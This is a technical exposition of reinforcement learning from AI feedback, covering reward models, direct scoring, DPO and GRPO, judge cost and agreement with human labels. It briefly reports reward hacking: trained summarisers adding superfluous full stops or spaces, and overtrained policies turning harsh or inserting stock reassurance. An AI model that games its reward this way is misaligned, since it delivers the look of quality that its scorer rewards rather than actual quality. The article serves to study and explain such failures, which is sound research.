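# Training language models on AI preference judgements: direct scoring, reward models and the size of the labeller

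## Learning from preferences, and replacing the human rater with a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgements of another. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. RLAIF keeps most of this method, but a second model, the labeller, reads the prompt and compares the candidate answers in place of a person. The main motive is to reduce cost. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

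### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Pre-training on a very large corpus teaches a language model to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). After pre-training alone, the model will continue a prompt but has no particular tendency to answer it well. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers, often written by people, to a set of prompts and train the model to reproduce them.

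Good demonstrations are expensive, and for many qualities there is no single correct answer to write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give safety, politeness and tone as examples, and note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of 21 models, in which a user asked for the name of the South African president. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", but the user preferred the reply from another model, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

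Each such choice is recorded as a preference pair, made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The pair includes no grade, so it is the same whether the rater found $y_w$ slightly better or vastly better.

### The reward model

A training run generates far more answers than people could compare, so RLHF trains a separate reward model on pairs that people have compared and uses it to score the answers. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single value.

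To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

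$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training lowers this loss by pushing the two scores towards the right order.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that scores can be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the policy that is optimal under the penalised objective described below. Answers to two different prompts that both score 3 therefore may not be equally good.

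None of this mathematics depends on who made the choice. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a model does. It then matters how closely the model's probability matches the human one, and how its errors affect later steps.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In the last stage the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning has its own word for a system that chooses actions, the policy, and here the policy is the language model in training: the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. The policy $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training seeks to maximise

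$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers the starting model would rarely give.

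The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two answers begin equally likely and differ by one point of reward, the optimal policy favours the better-scored answer by about 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. Lee and colleagues put weight $1-\beta$ on the reward and $\beta$ on the penalty, which changes only the scale of $\beta$, and they set $\beta$ to 0.05.

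The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. If the policy moves far from such answers, it may produce text that scores highly but has little merit, a failure called reward hacking. After reinforcement learning, the summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments often ended in superfluous full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and the team removed these before people rated the summaries.

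### Three training algorithms

The objective defines what to maximise but not how. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Most of the studies of AI feedback instead use one of the following methods.

REINFORCE with a baseline samples an answer, obtains its reward and subtracts a prediction of that reward. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The prediction comes from a second network, the value model, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy. Lee and colleagues used this method rather than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was more common in early RLHF and also limits the size of each update.

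Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four answers with rewards 2, 4, 6 and 8 get values of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If all four get the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the group, which matters when the scorer is a model that often gives the same grade. GRPO became popular on mathematical problems, where a program can check the answer, but the reward can also come from a judging model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

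Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the reward model and with reinforcement learning. It uses the reward-model loss given above, with the score $r(x,y)$ replaced by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

so that the policy raises the probability of preferred answers, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of rejected ones. In its original form the pairs are fixed before training starts. In the online version of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, the current policy writes two fresh answers at each step, a labeller picks one, and the policy learns from that pair. No scalar reward appears anywhere.

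### Where AI feedback came from

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in 2022. They wanted to train a helpful and harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their procedure had two stages. In the first, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts using short written principles (the "constitution"), and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen.

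In the second stage, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness. They then used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

Lee and colleagues later wrote that this work had not directly compared human with AI feedback. That is fair as a remark about labels, because the comparison Bai and colleagues did run varied more than the labels. Crowdworkers compared their policies with policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and found the new ones more harmless. But the policies trained on AI feedback started from a model already fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the others started from a plain pre-trained model. The instructions to raters had also changed. When the human harmlessness labels were collected, crowdworkers simply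 chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion. In the final tests, raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, so the human-label policies were in effect judged by a different standard from the one they were trained on.

Lee and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison of human and AI labels in a paper first circulated in 2023 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. For each task, they trained the same starting policy twice with the same reinforcement learning procedure, once using a reward model fitted to human labels and once using one fitted to AI labels. Human raters judged the results broadly comparable. The paper also introduced direct RLAIF, in which the labeller itself scores each of the policy's answers during training, without a reward model.

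### Two questions about the labeller

One reason to leave out the reward model is that it loses accuracy as the policy changes. Developers typically fit it to answers from the initial policy, and the policy's answers look less and less like those as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues call this loss of accuracy staleness. Developers could fit a new reward model from time to time, but that is slow. A labeller that scores answers directly avoids the problem because it was never fitted to the early answers. Its judgement also does not have to pass through a second, often smaller, model before reaching the policy.

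The main reason to keep the reward model is to save computation. With one, the labeller finishes processing the pairs before reinforcement learning begins, whereas in direct RLAIF, which has no reward model, it has to process every answer the policy produces. Lee and colleagues used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller in their main experiments but switched to the extra-small version for direct RLAIF to save computation.

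The effect of a more capable labeller is hard to separate from the choice between direct scoring and a reward model. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between using a strong labeller to train a reward model and using a weaker one to score the policy's answers directly. Bai and colleagues had already found that larger models identify the better answer more often, but the extra accuracy is worth paying for only if it improves the finished policy.

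### Two meanings of "direct"

The word "direct" is used in two senses here. In direct RLAIF, it means that the reward comes straight from the labeller. In direct preference optimisation, it means that the policy learns straight from preference pairs, with no explicit reward model. Those pairs may come from people or from a model. Guo and colleagues extend the second sense to a family of methods they call "direct alignment from preferences". *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) combines the two senses, since it updates the policy without a separate reward model and uses scalar rewards from an AI judge.

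| Method | Separate reward model | Labeller runs during training | Signal that reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model RLAIF | Yes | No | A score from the reward model |
| Direct RLAIF | No | Yes | A score from the labeller |
| DPO on fixed AI-labelled pairs | No | No | A choice between two stored answers |
| Online DPO with AI feedback | No | Yes | A choice between two fresh answers |

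### Agreement, reward and quality

Three measurements can be taken as evidence that a labeller is good. The agreement rate is the share of fixed answer pairs on which the labeller prefers the answer that a human preferred. It takes little compute because it needs no training run, and the answers usually come from models other than the policy. The training reward is the score that the policy receives during training, from the same scorer whose scores it is being trained to raise. Evaluators outside the training loop measure the quality of the finished policy by comparing its answers with those of another policy, and they usually report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that it wins.

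A rising training reward is weak evidence of quality. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long on AI feedback became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. High agreement on a fixed set of answer pairs doesn't show that a reward model will work as a training target. Liu and colleagues explain that a model can be accurate on average over the answers in its dataset and still fail, because optimisation favours the answers whose scores most overstate their quality, and these may be rare or absent in the data.

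Lee and colleagues found a small example of this in summarisation, using two reward models fitted to AI labels from two different prompts. One matched held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, yet the policy trained against the less accurate one had the higher win rate. Two policies on one task cannot establish a rule, but they show that a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy.

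## How a labeller's judgement becomes a reward

Those two summarisation policies differed only in the labelling prompt. The prompt is one of several choices involved in turning a language model's next-token probabilities into the number that a training algorithm requires for each answer. Lee and colleagues published their prompts and most of their settings, so readers can follow both of their procedures from start to finish.

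### From a comparison to a soft label

For reward-model RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used an off-the-shelf labeller, meaning a general-purpose model with no further tuning for the task. The prompt for each pair of summaries began with a preamble describing the task, sometimes followed by worked examples. Next came the Reddit post, the two candidate summaries (numbered 1 and 2) and the words "Preferred Summary=", which make "1" or "2" the natural next token. The team wrote two versions of the preamble. In the basic one they asked only which summary was better, and in the detailed one they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions to human raters do.

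The labeller does not have to write out its choice. Lee and colleagues read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", and turned them into a preference for the first summary:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}.$$

Suppose the labeller gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the other 0.40 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The formula ignores the rest and divides 0.48 by 0.60, which gives 0.8. The team used this probability, rather than recording only the likelier token or having the labeller write a verdict and searching the text for it, because the probability also shows how strong the preference is.

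For summarisation and helpful dialogue, the labeller wrote a rationale before judging. The team replaced the ending of the prompt with a request to explain which answer was better, and the labeller wrote up to 512 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The team then gave the labeller the original prompt, the rationale and the usual ending, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The label therefore depends on the rationale, including any mistakes in it. In one published example, the labeller preferred one summary after faulting the other for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, a claim that summary did not make.

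For harmless dialogue, the prompt included two worked examples but no rationale. The labeller was instructed to pick the more *harmful* answer, so its choice has to be reversed before it can serve as a preference for harmlessness.

A labeller may also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The tests in the next section show that small labellers are especially prone to this. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. If answer A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A labeller that always gave 0.9 to the first answer would produce an average of 0.5 for each, which is correct because its scores depend only on the order of the answers.

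The 0.8 and 0.4 in the example are contradictory verdicts, one for A and one for B. Averaging the probabilities keeps a slight preference for A, whereas counting the verdicts would give a draw. Some teams discard pairs with contradictory verdicts. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small project in which a judge compared 382 pairs of answers in two passes, and the researchers kept the 307 pairs on which the passes agreed. Discarding the others makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it probably also removes many of the closest pairs, which soft labels would have marked as nearly equal.

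### Fitting the reward model to soft labels

The reward-model loss in the previous section assumed a definite choice. With a soft label, the loss becomes a cross-entropy between two probabilities, the labeller's and the reward model's. Writing $d = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$ for the gap between the two scores, and $p$ for the labeller's preference for A,

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

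Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when the reward model's probability equals the labeller's. The best gap is therefore

$$d^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A soft label gives the reward model a finite target for the gap between its two scores. For a label of 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of A, the target is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The loss is 0.67 at that gap and rises to 0.93 if the model puts A two points ahead. With a definite choice, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training pushes the scores apart without limit. The reward model will not hit every target, because one set of parameters has to fit all the pairs.

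Reinforcement learning can turn a small gap in reward between two answers into a strong preference for one of them. With Lee and colleagues' weights of 0.95 on the reward and 0.05 on the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between the answers by $\exp(19d)$, where $d$ is the gap. For a gap of $\ln 1.5$, this is $1.5^{19}$, or about 2,200. Two answers that started out equally likely, and that the labeller could barely separate, would end up with odds of 2,200 to 1, although a real run stops well short of the optimum.

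For summarisation, the pairs came from an existing OpenAI dataset of about 92,000 comparisons, and the reward model, a PaLM 2 Extra-Small, trained on them for two or three passes. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, in which the reward model learns to reproduce the preferences of a much larger model. OpenAI's models had written the summaries in the dataset, often with two different models summarising the same post. The reward model had therefore never trained on the starting policy's own summaries, so there was already some mismatch between its training data and the policy's output before reinforcement learning began.

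During reinforcement learning, the policy reads a Reddit post and writes a summary, and the reward model scores the complete text. Every token before the last has a reward of zero. Since the method does not discount later rewards, each token's return is simply the final score $R$, and the loss for one summary is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PG} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\,\big(R - V(x, a_{<t})\big),$$

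where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $V$ is the value model's prediction of the score from the text so far. A good score raises the probability of weak sentences along with strong ones, and only repetition over many summaries can separate them.

Training ran for eight passes through the posts. The team then picked four checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) that scored highly on held-out prompts. An off-the-shelf language model compared their summaries with the starting policy's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples themselves. AI judgement thus supplied the reward and also helped select the finished policy.

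### Scoring answers directly

In direct RLAIF, the labeller is prompted to act as an expert rater and score each summary the policy writes from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The post and the summary follow this instruction, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". For helpful dialogue, the scale runs from useless and dishonest to perfectly helpful and honest.

Lee and colleagues again used the probabilities instead of a written answer. They took the labeller's probability for each of the ten scores, rescaled these to sum to one, and computed the mean:

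$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the labeller puts probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the scores 6, 7 and 8, the mean is $0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3$. The last step rescales the result to the range from −1 to 1. A linear map does this with

$$r = \frac{2(s-1)}{9} - 1,$$

which turns 7.3 into 0.4. The policy then trains on this number exactly as it would on a reward model's score.

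The mean keeps distinctions that a single grade would lose. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same three scores has a mean of 6.9 and a reward of 0.31. The most likely grade for both summaries is 7, so a labeller that output only that grade would give them the same reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same probability-weighted mean on a 0 to 9 scale to give GRPO a more discriminating signal. The calculation requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

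The two kinds of reward are on different scales. Direct scores have fixed ends, so they can differ by at most two points, while the gap between a reward model's scores has no limit. At Lee and colleagues' setting of $\beta$, the 0.09 difference between the two summaries above corresponds to optimal odds of about 5 to 1, far below the 2,200 to 1 that followed from a 60–40 label. An experiment that switches between the two kinds of reward without adjusting $\beta$ may therefore also change how strongly the penalty constrains the policy.

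### What each route gives up

A reward model goes stale as training moves the language model's answers away from those the reward model learned from. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation runs, the average summary grew from 132 characters before reinforcement learning to 164 after it, and length is only the easiest change to measure. Each refit of the reward model requires labelling new answers.

An off-the-shelf labeller does not go stale in this way, but it can still misjudge text unlike its training data, and reinforcement learning will favour such text if it scores well. Direct scoring removes one cause of bad rewards but leaves others, as the simulations in a later section show.

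The main drawback of direct scoring is that the labeller no longer compares answers side by side. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list three weaknesses of grading long answers one at a time. A grade of 7 may stand for different levels of quality on different prompts. Several answers to one prompt may get nearly the same grade, even though GRPO learns only from differences between those grades. As training goes on, the policy may satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria every time, so those criteria no longer separate good answers from better ones.

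Grading answers separately can produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, which left 66.5% of pairs tied. On 7,000 pairs where the same model saw both answers together and could declare a tie, it did so 3.9% of the time. The judge could evidently tell most of the answers apart, but it often gave them the same grade when it scored them separately. Using a probability-weighted mean would have broken some of those ties, but the judge would still have scored each answer without seeing the other.

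A stronger judge does not necessarily give better scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on descriptions of a simulated craft trying to land, and checked them against the task's own reward. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. Flash's scores clustered near the ends of the scale, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so half of the pairs within a checkpoint were tied. The gaps are small, and landing a craft is very different from writing a summary, but the result suggests that a developer who pays for a more capable labeller may get better comparisons without getting better scores.

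Direct scoring also often omits the rationale. In Lee and colleagues' prompt, the score comes straight after "SCORE:", so the labeller has no room to explain it. A developer can ask for an explanation, but the labeller must then write a paragraph for every answer in the training run, whereas training with a reward model requires rationales only for the stored pairs. Direct scoring does avoid position bias, since a prompt with one answer has no order to reverse, and the developer doesn't have to label pairs or fit a reward model. Human raters' comparisons of policies trained by the two methods appear with the other human-rated training runs.

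### Comparisons on fresh answers

Several designs have a judge compare the policy's current answers. Online DPO is the simplest. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used it to train policies that write stories. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt and a judge compared them in both orders. The training program added the two verdicts and dropped the pair if they cancelled out. An unreadable verdict counted as zero, so one readable verdict was enough to keep a pair. The program then applied the same loss to the remaining pairs that DPO applies to stored pairs. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that a squared loss or a hinge-like one can replace the logarithm in that loss.

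This approach discards the strength of the preference. The answer that got 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other would win once and lose once, so the pair would drop out. A pair with 0.55 in both orders would stay in and count as much as a pair with 0.95. *Direct Advantage Regression* criticises online AI feedback for this, arguing that binary preferences limit what a language model can contribute as a labeller.

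Querying the labeller during training also makes the feedback easier to change, whichever form the judgement takes. Guo and colleagues found that they could steer the feedback by changing the instructions in the labeller's prompt. With a reward model, researchers have to relabel the pairs and fit a new model before a new instruction affects the policy.

GRPO needs a number for each answer, and a judge that only makes comparisons can supply one through the win rate within the group. For a group of $G$ answers, Liu and colleagues set

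$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,\big].$$

In a group of eight answers, one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. If each pair has exactly one winner, the rewards in a group always average one half, however good the answers are. The training reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is improving, and Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing its answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

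Comparing every pair takes many judgements, since eight answers make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. Yang and colleagues reduce the number with a knockout tournament. They shuffle eight answers to a research question and split them into small groups. A judge picks the winners of each group, which receive a point and go on to the next round. With groups of two, the overall winner collects three points and an answer that loses its first match gets none. A single draw may be unlucky, so they repeat the tournament and add up the points. They then rescale the totals so that the best of the eight answers has a reward of about 1 and the worst a reward of 0. A side effect is that the best of eight poor answers gets as high a reward as the best of eight excellent ones.

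*IRPM* (2026) moves the comparisons out of the policy's training and into the judge's. It uses preference pairs to train a judge that grades single answers. During training, the judge grades the preferred and rejected answers several times each, and its reward comes from comparing the two sets of grades. Once trained, the judge needs only one call per answer.

### Judges that are trained first and then queried

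IRPM's judge is a generative reward model. It learns from preference data, as a scalar reward model does, but it can still generate text, so it can reason before it gives a verdict. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a general version of this method, in which a language model learns by reinforcement learning to judge answers, and its judgements then serve as rewards for training a policy. The judgements may be grades, comparisons of two answers or rankings of several, with or without a reference answer to check against.

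Liu and colleagues trained judges of this kind from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied about 164,000 graded examples. Judges without reasoning learned to output the grade directly. Judges with reasoning first imitated the larger model's written reasoning and then went through GRPO, with a reward that depended on how close the predicted grade $\hat{s}$ came to the larger model's grade $s$:

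$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}.$$

Here 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. Predicting 7 when the larger model gave 5 earns a reward of 0.95, and predicting 0 when it gave 9 earns 0. An output with no valid grade loses a full point. Most of the gain from this second stage came from better formatting. The share of the judges' outputs that were malformed fell from 5 to 10% before the stage to less than 1% after it.

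The order of the two responses needs attention when training a judge as well as when using one. Raychev and colleagues showed their judges every labelled pair in both orders. When they trained reasoning judges with GRPO, they also added a bonus for getting a pair right in both orders, but later worked out that it had no effect. Within each group, the bonus doubled the reward for either every correct verdict or none. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 produce the same update as rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2.

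A judge that scores answers throughout the policy's training can still become stale if it was itself trained on a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues' judges scored the policy's answers at every step, as in direct RLAIF, but they had learned to grade from a fixed collection of other models' answers. As with a scalar reward model, the policy's answers moved steadily away from the judges' training data.

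### Counting the cost

Lee and colleagues did not report their total number of labeller calls, but the sizes of their summarisation datasets allow a rough estimate. Labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders to train a reward model takes up to 184,000 calls. Direct scoring uses a dataset of 123,000 posts, of which about 5% are held out. If the policy writes one summary for each of the remaining 117,000 posts in each of eight passes, the labeller has to score roughly 935,000 summaries, about five times as many.

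A labelling call usually takes more compute than a direct score, because it involves two summaries and usually a written rationale, while a direct score involves one summary and no writing. The reward-model route also has to score those 935,000 summaries, but it uses the reward model to do so. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward model and the direct labeller were both PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so scoring a summary probably took about the same compute either way, and direct scoring saved the whole labelling stage. A reward model can save compute when the labeller is much larger than the reward model or writes a rationale each time. Training for longer or running more experiments with the same reward model also requires no further labelling calls, whereas direct scoring requires a call to the labeller for every answer.

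Lee and colleagues also estimated prices, which are now out of date. At OpenAI's rates for GPT-4 in September 2023, an 830-token prompt with a 61-token rationale, run in both orders, cost about $0.06 per pair. Google Cloud's human annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. Labelling 92,000 pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with human annotators. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model, and it uses the price of GPT-4 although PaLM 2 produced the labels in the experiments.

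How a design uses comparisons can matter more than the price of each call. The table lists the number of judge calls per prompt, calculated from each procedure.

| Design | Answers per prompt | Judge calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per answer | 8 | 8 |
| Every pair, in one order | 8 | 28 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 8 | 56 |
| Knockout in groups of two, run three times | 8 | 21 |
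| Knockout in groups of four with two winners each, run eight times | 8 | 24 |
| Online DPO, in both orders | 2 | 2 |

Online DPO compares each pair of answers in both orders, so it needs one call per answer, the same as grading. The main runs of Raychev and colleagues each took around 177,000 calls, with 192 prompts per step and about 460 steps. That is close to the total for labelling Lee and colleagues' stored pairs. Raychev and colleagues also found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts made their judges slightly more accurate, but they used a single verdict per order in training to save computation.

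Reasoning before grading takes additional compute. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths, and these wrote on average 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a grade. The policy's answers could be at most 2,048 tokens long, so the judge with the longest reasoning sometimes wrote more than the answer it was grading. In the standard set-up, the team trained the policy on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each and ran the reasoning judge on another four. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours, several times what the reported settings imply for training it.

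Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as grading on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did not attempt larger experiments with it. The slowdown is consistent with the table, where comparing every pair in both orders takes seven times as many calls as grading. A trained reward model may avoid the trade-off if the developer has enough preference data from the task. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on predicting which of two generated websites people will prefer, notes that such a model can be both more accurate and cheaper to run than an off-the-shelf judge, but that an off-the-shelf judge lets developers use the most capable models without any training.

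## Tests of agreement with human preferences

The agreement rate is the share of fixed answer pairs on which a labeller and a person choose the same answer, so guessing gives 50%. Lee and colleagues first round each soft label to a definite choice, so a preference of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99, whether the choice is right or wrong. This makes the test crude, but every labeller sees the same answers, so a clear difference between two rates must come from the labellers or their prompts.

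### Three sizes of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues ran the test on summarisation with three sizes of PaLM 2. They sampled 15% of the training pairs in OpenAI's comparison dataset and kept only those where the human annotator was highly confident (a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale). That left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. For each of the two dialogue tasks, they used a 10% sample of about the same size, without the confidence filter.

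Agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large (L), 73.8% for Small (S) and 62.7% for Extra-Small (XS). With about 3,500 pairs, each rate has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so chance does not explain the gaps. The paper gives no parameter counts, so the results show that larger labellers agreed more often, but not how much agreement would rise if a labeller doubled in size. The policies in these experiments were also PaLM 2 XS, which makes the 62.7% figure relevant to same-size labelling.

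### How much position bias could explain

The team also swapped the order of the two summaries and counted how often each labeller chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. PaLM 2 L did this on 18% of pairs, S on 21% and XS on 56%. On these pairs, L chose the first summary 94% of the time, while S chose the second 91% of the time. XS chose the second 99% of the time, so it picked the second summary in both orders on more than half of all pairs.

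A rough calculation shows how far this could account for the size gap. Suppose that every conflicting pair is a coin toss, so that the labeller matches the human choice half the time. If $A$ is the agreement rate on all pairs, $c$ the share of conflicting pairs and $u$ the agreement rate on the others, then

$$A = (1-c)\,u + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{A - c/2}{1-c}.$$

| Labeller | Agreement on all pairs | Conflicting pairs | Implied agreement on the other pairs |
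|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | about 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | about 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | about 79% |

On this assumption, the gap between L and XS shrinks from 15 points to about 5 when each is scored only on the pairs where it was consistent. If XS had been inconsistent on only 18% of pairs and had kept its 79% agreement on the rest, its overall agreement would have been about 74%. Position bias would then explain 11 of the 15 points, but only about one of the four points between L and S, which were inconsistent at similar rates.

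These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the smallest model's accuracy. Pairs on which a labeller gives the same verdict twice are likely to be easier than the rest. XS was consistent on only 44% of pairs, so its 79% probably comes from an easier set than L's 84%. The coin-toss assumption also affects the result, because Lee and colleagues average the two orders, and the average on a conflicting pair may still favour the response humans chose. If both models matched the human choice on 55% of their conflicting pairs, the implied rate on consistent pairs would drop to 73% for XS but only to 83% for L. Position bias would then explain about 7 of the 15 points.

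### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People disagree about which summary is better, so no labeller can agree with all of them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the summary comparisons, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% of the time when one was written by a person and the other came from a supervised baseline. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

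Lee and colleagues compared their 78% with this 73–77% range and concluded that the labeller performed well in absolute terms. The comparison does not show that the labeller is better than a human annotator, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the annotator was sure. The human figures leave out pairs on which someone was indifferent but include every other level of confidence. Two people would presumably also agree more often on pairs where the annotator was sure.

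A model can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, even on identical pairs. Both people's choices are noisy, while a model that always picks the more popular summary adds no noise. Suppose each person independently picks the popular summary with probability $q$. Two people then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, but the model agrees with any one of them with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 73% agreement between people implies a $q$ of about 0.84, so the model's limit is about 84%. At the other extreme, people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the limit is 73%, the same as the agreement between two people. If two people agree 77% of the time, the same reasoning gives a limit between 77% and 87%.

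For the same reason, a model will score higher against majority votes than against individual labellers' choices. In the OpenAI data, taking the most common choice of three labellers instead of a single labeller's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### What prompting adds at a fixed size

Lee and colleagues tested eleven prompts on summarisation with PaLM 2 L as the labeller, and ten of them on the dialogue tasks. The table gives a selection.

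| Prompt | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with rationale | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Basic, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with rationale | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

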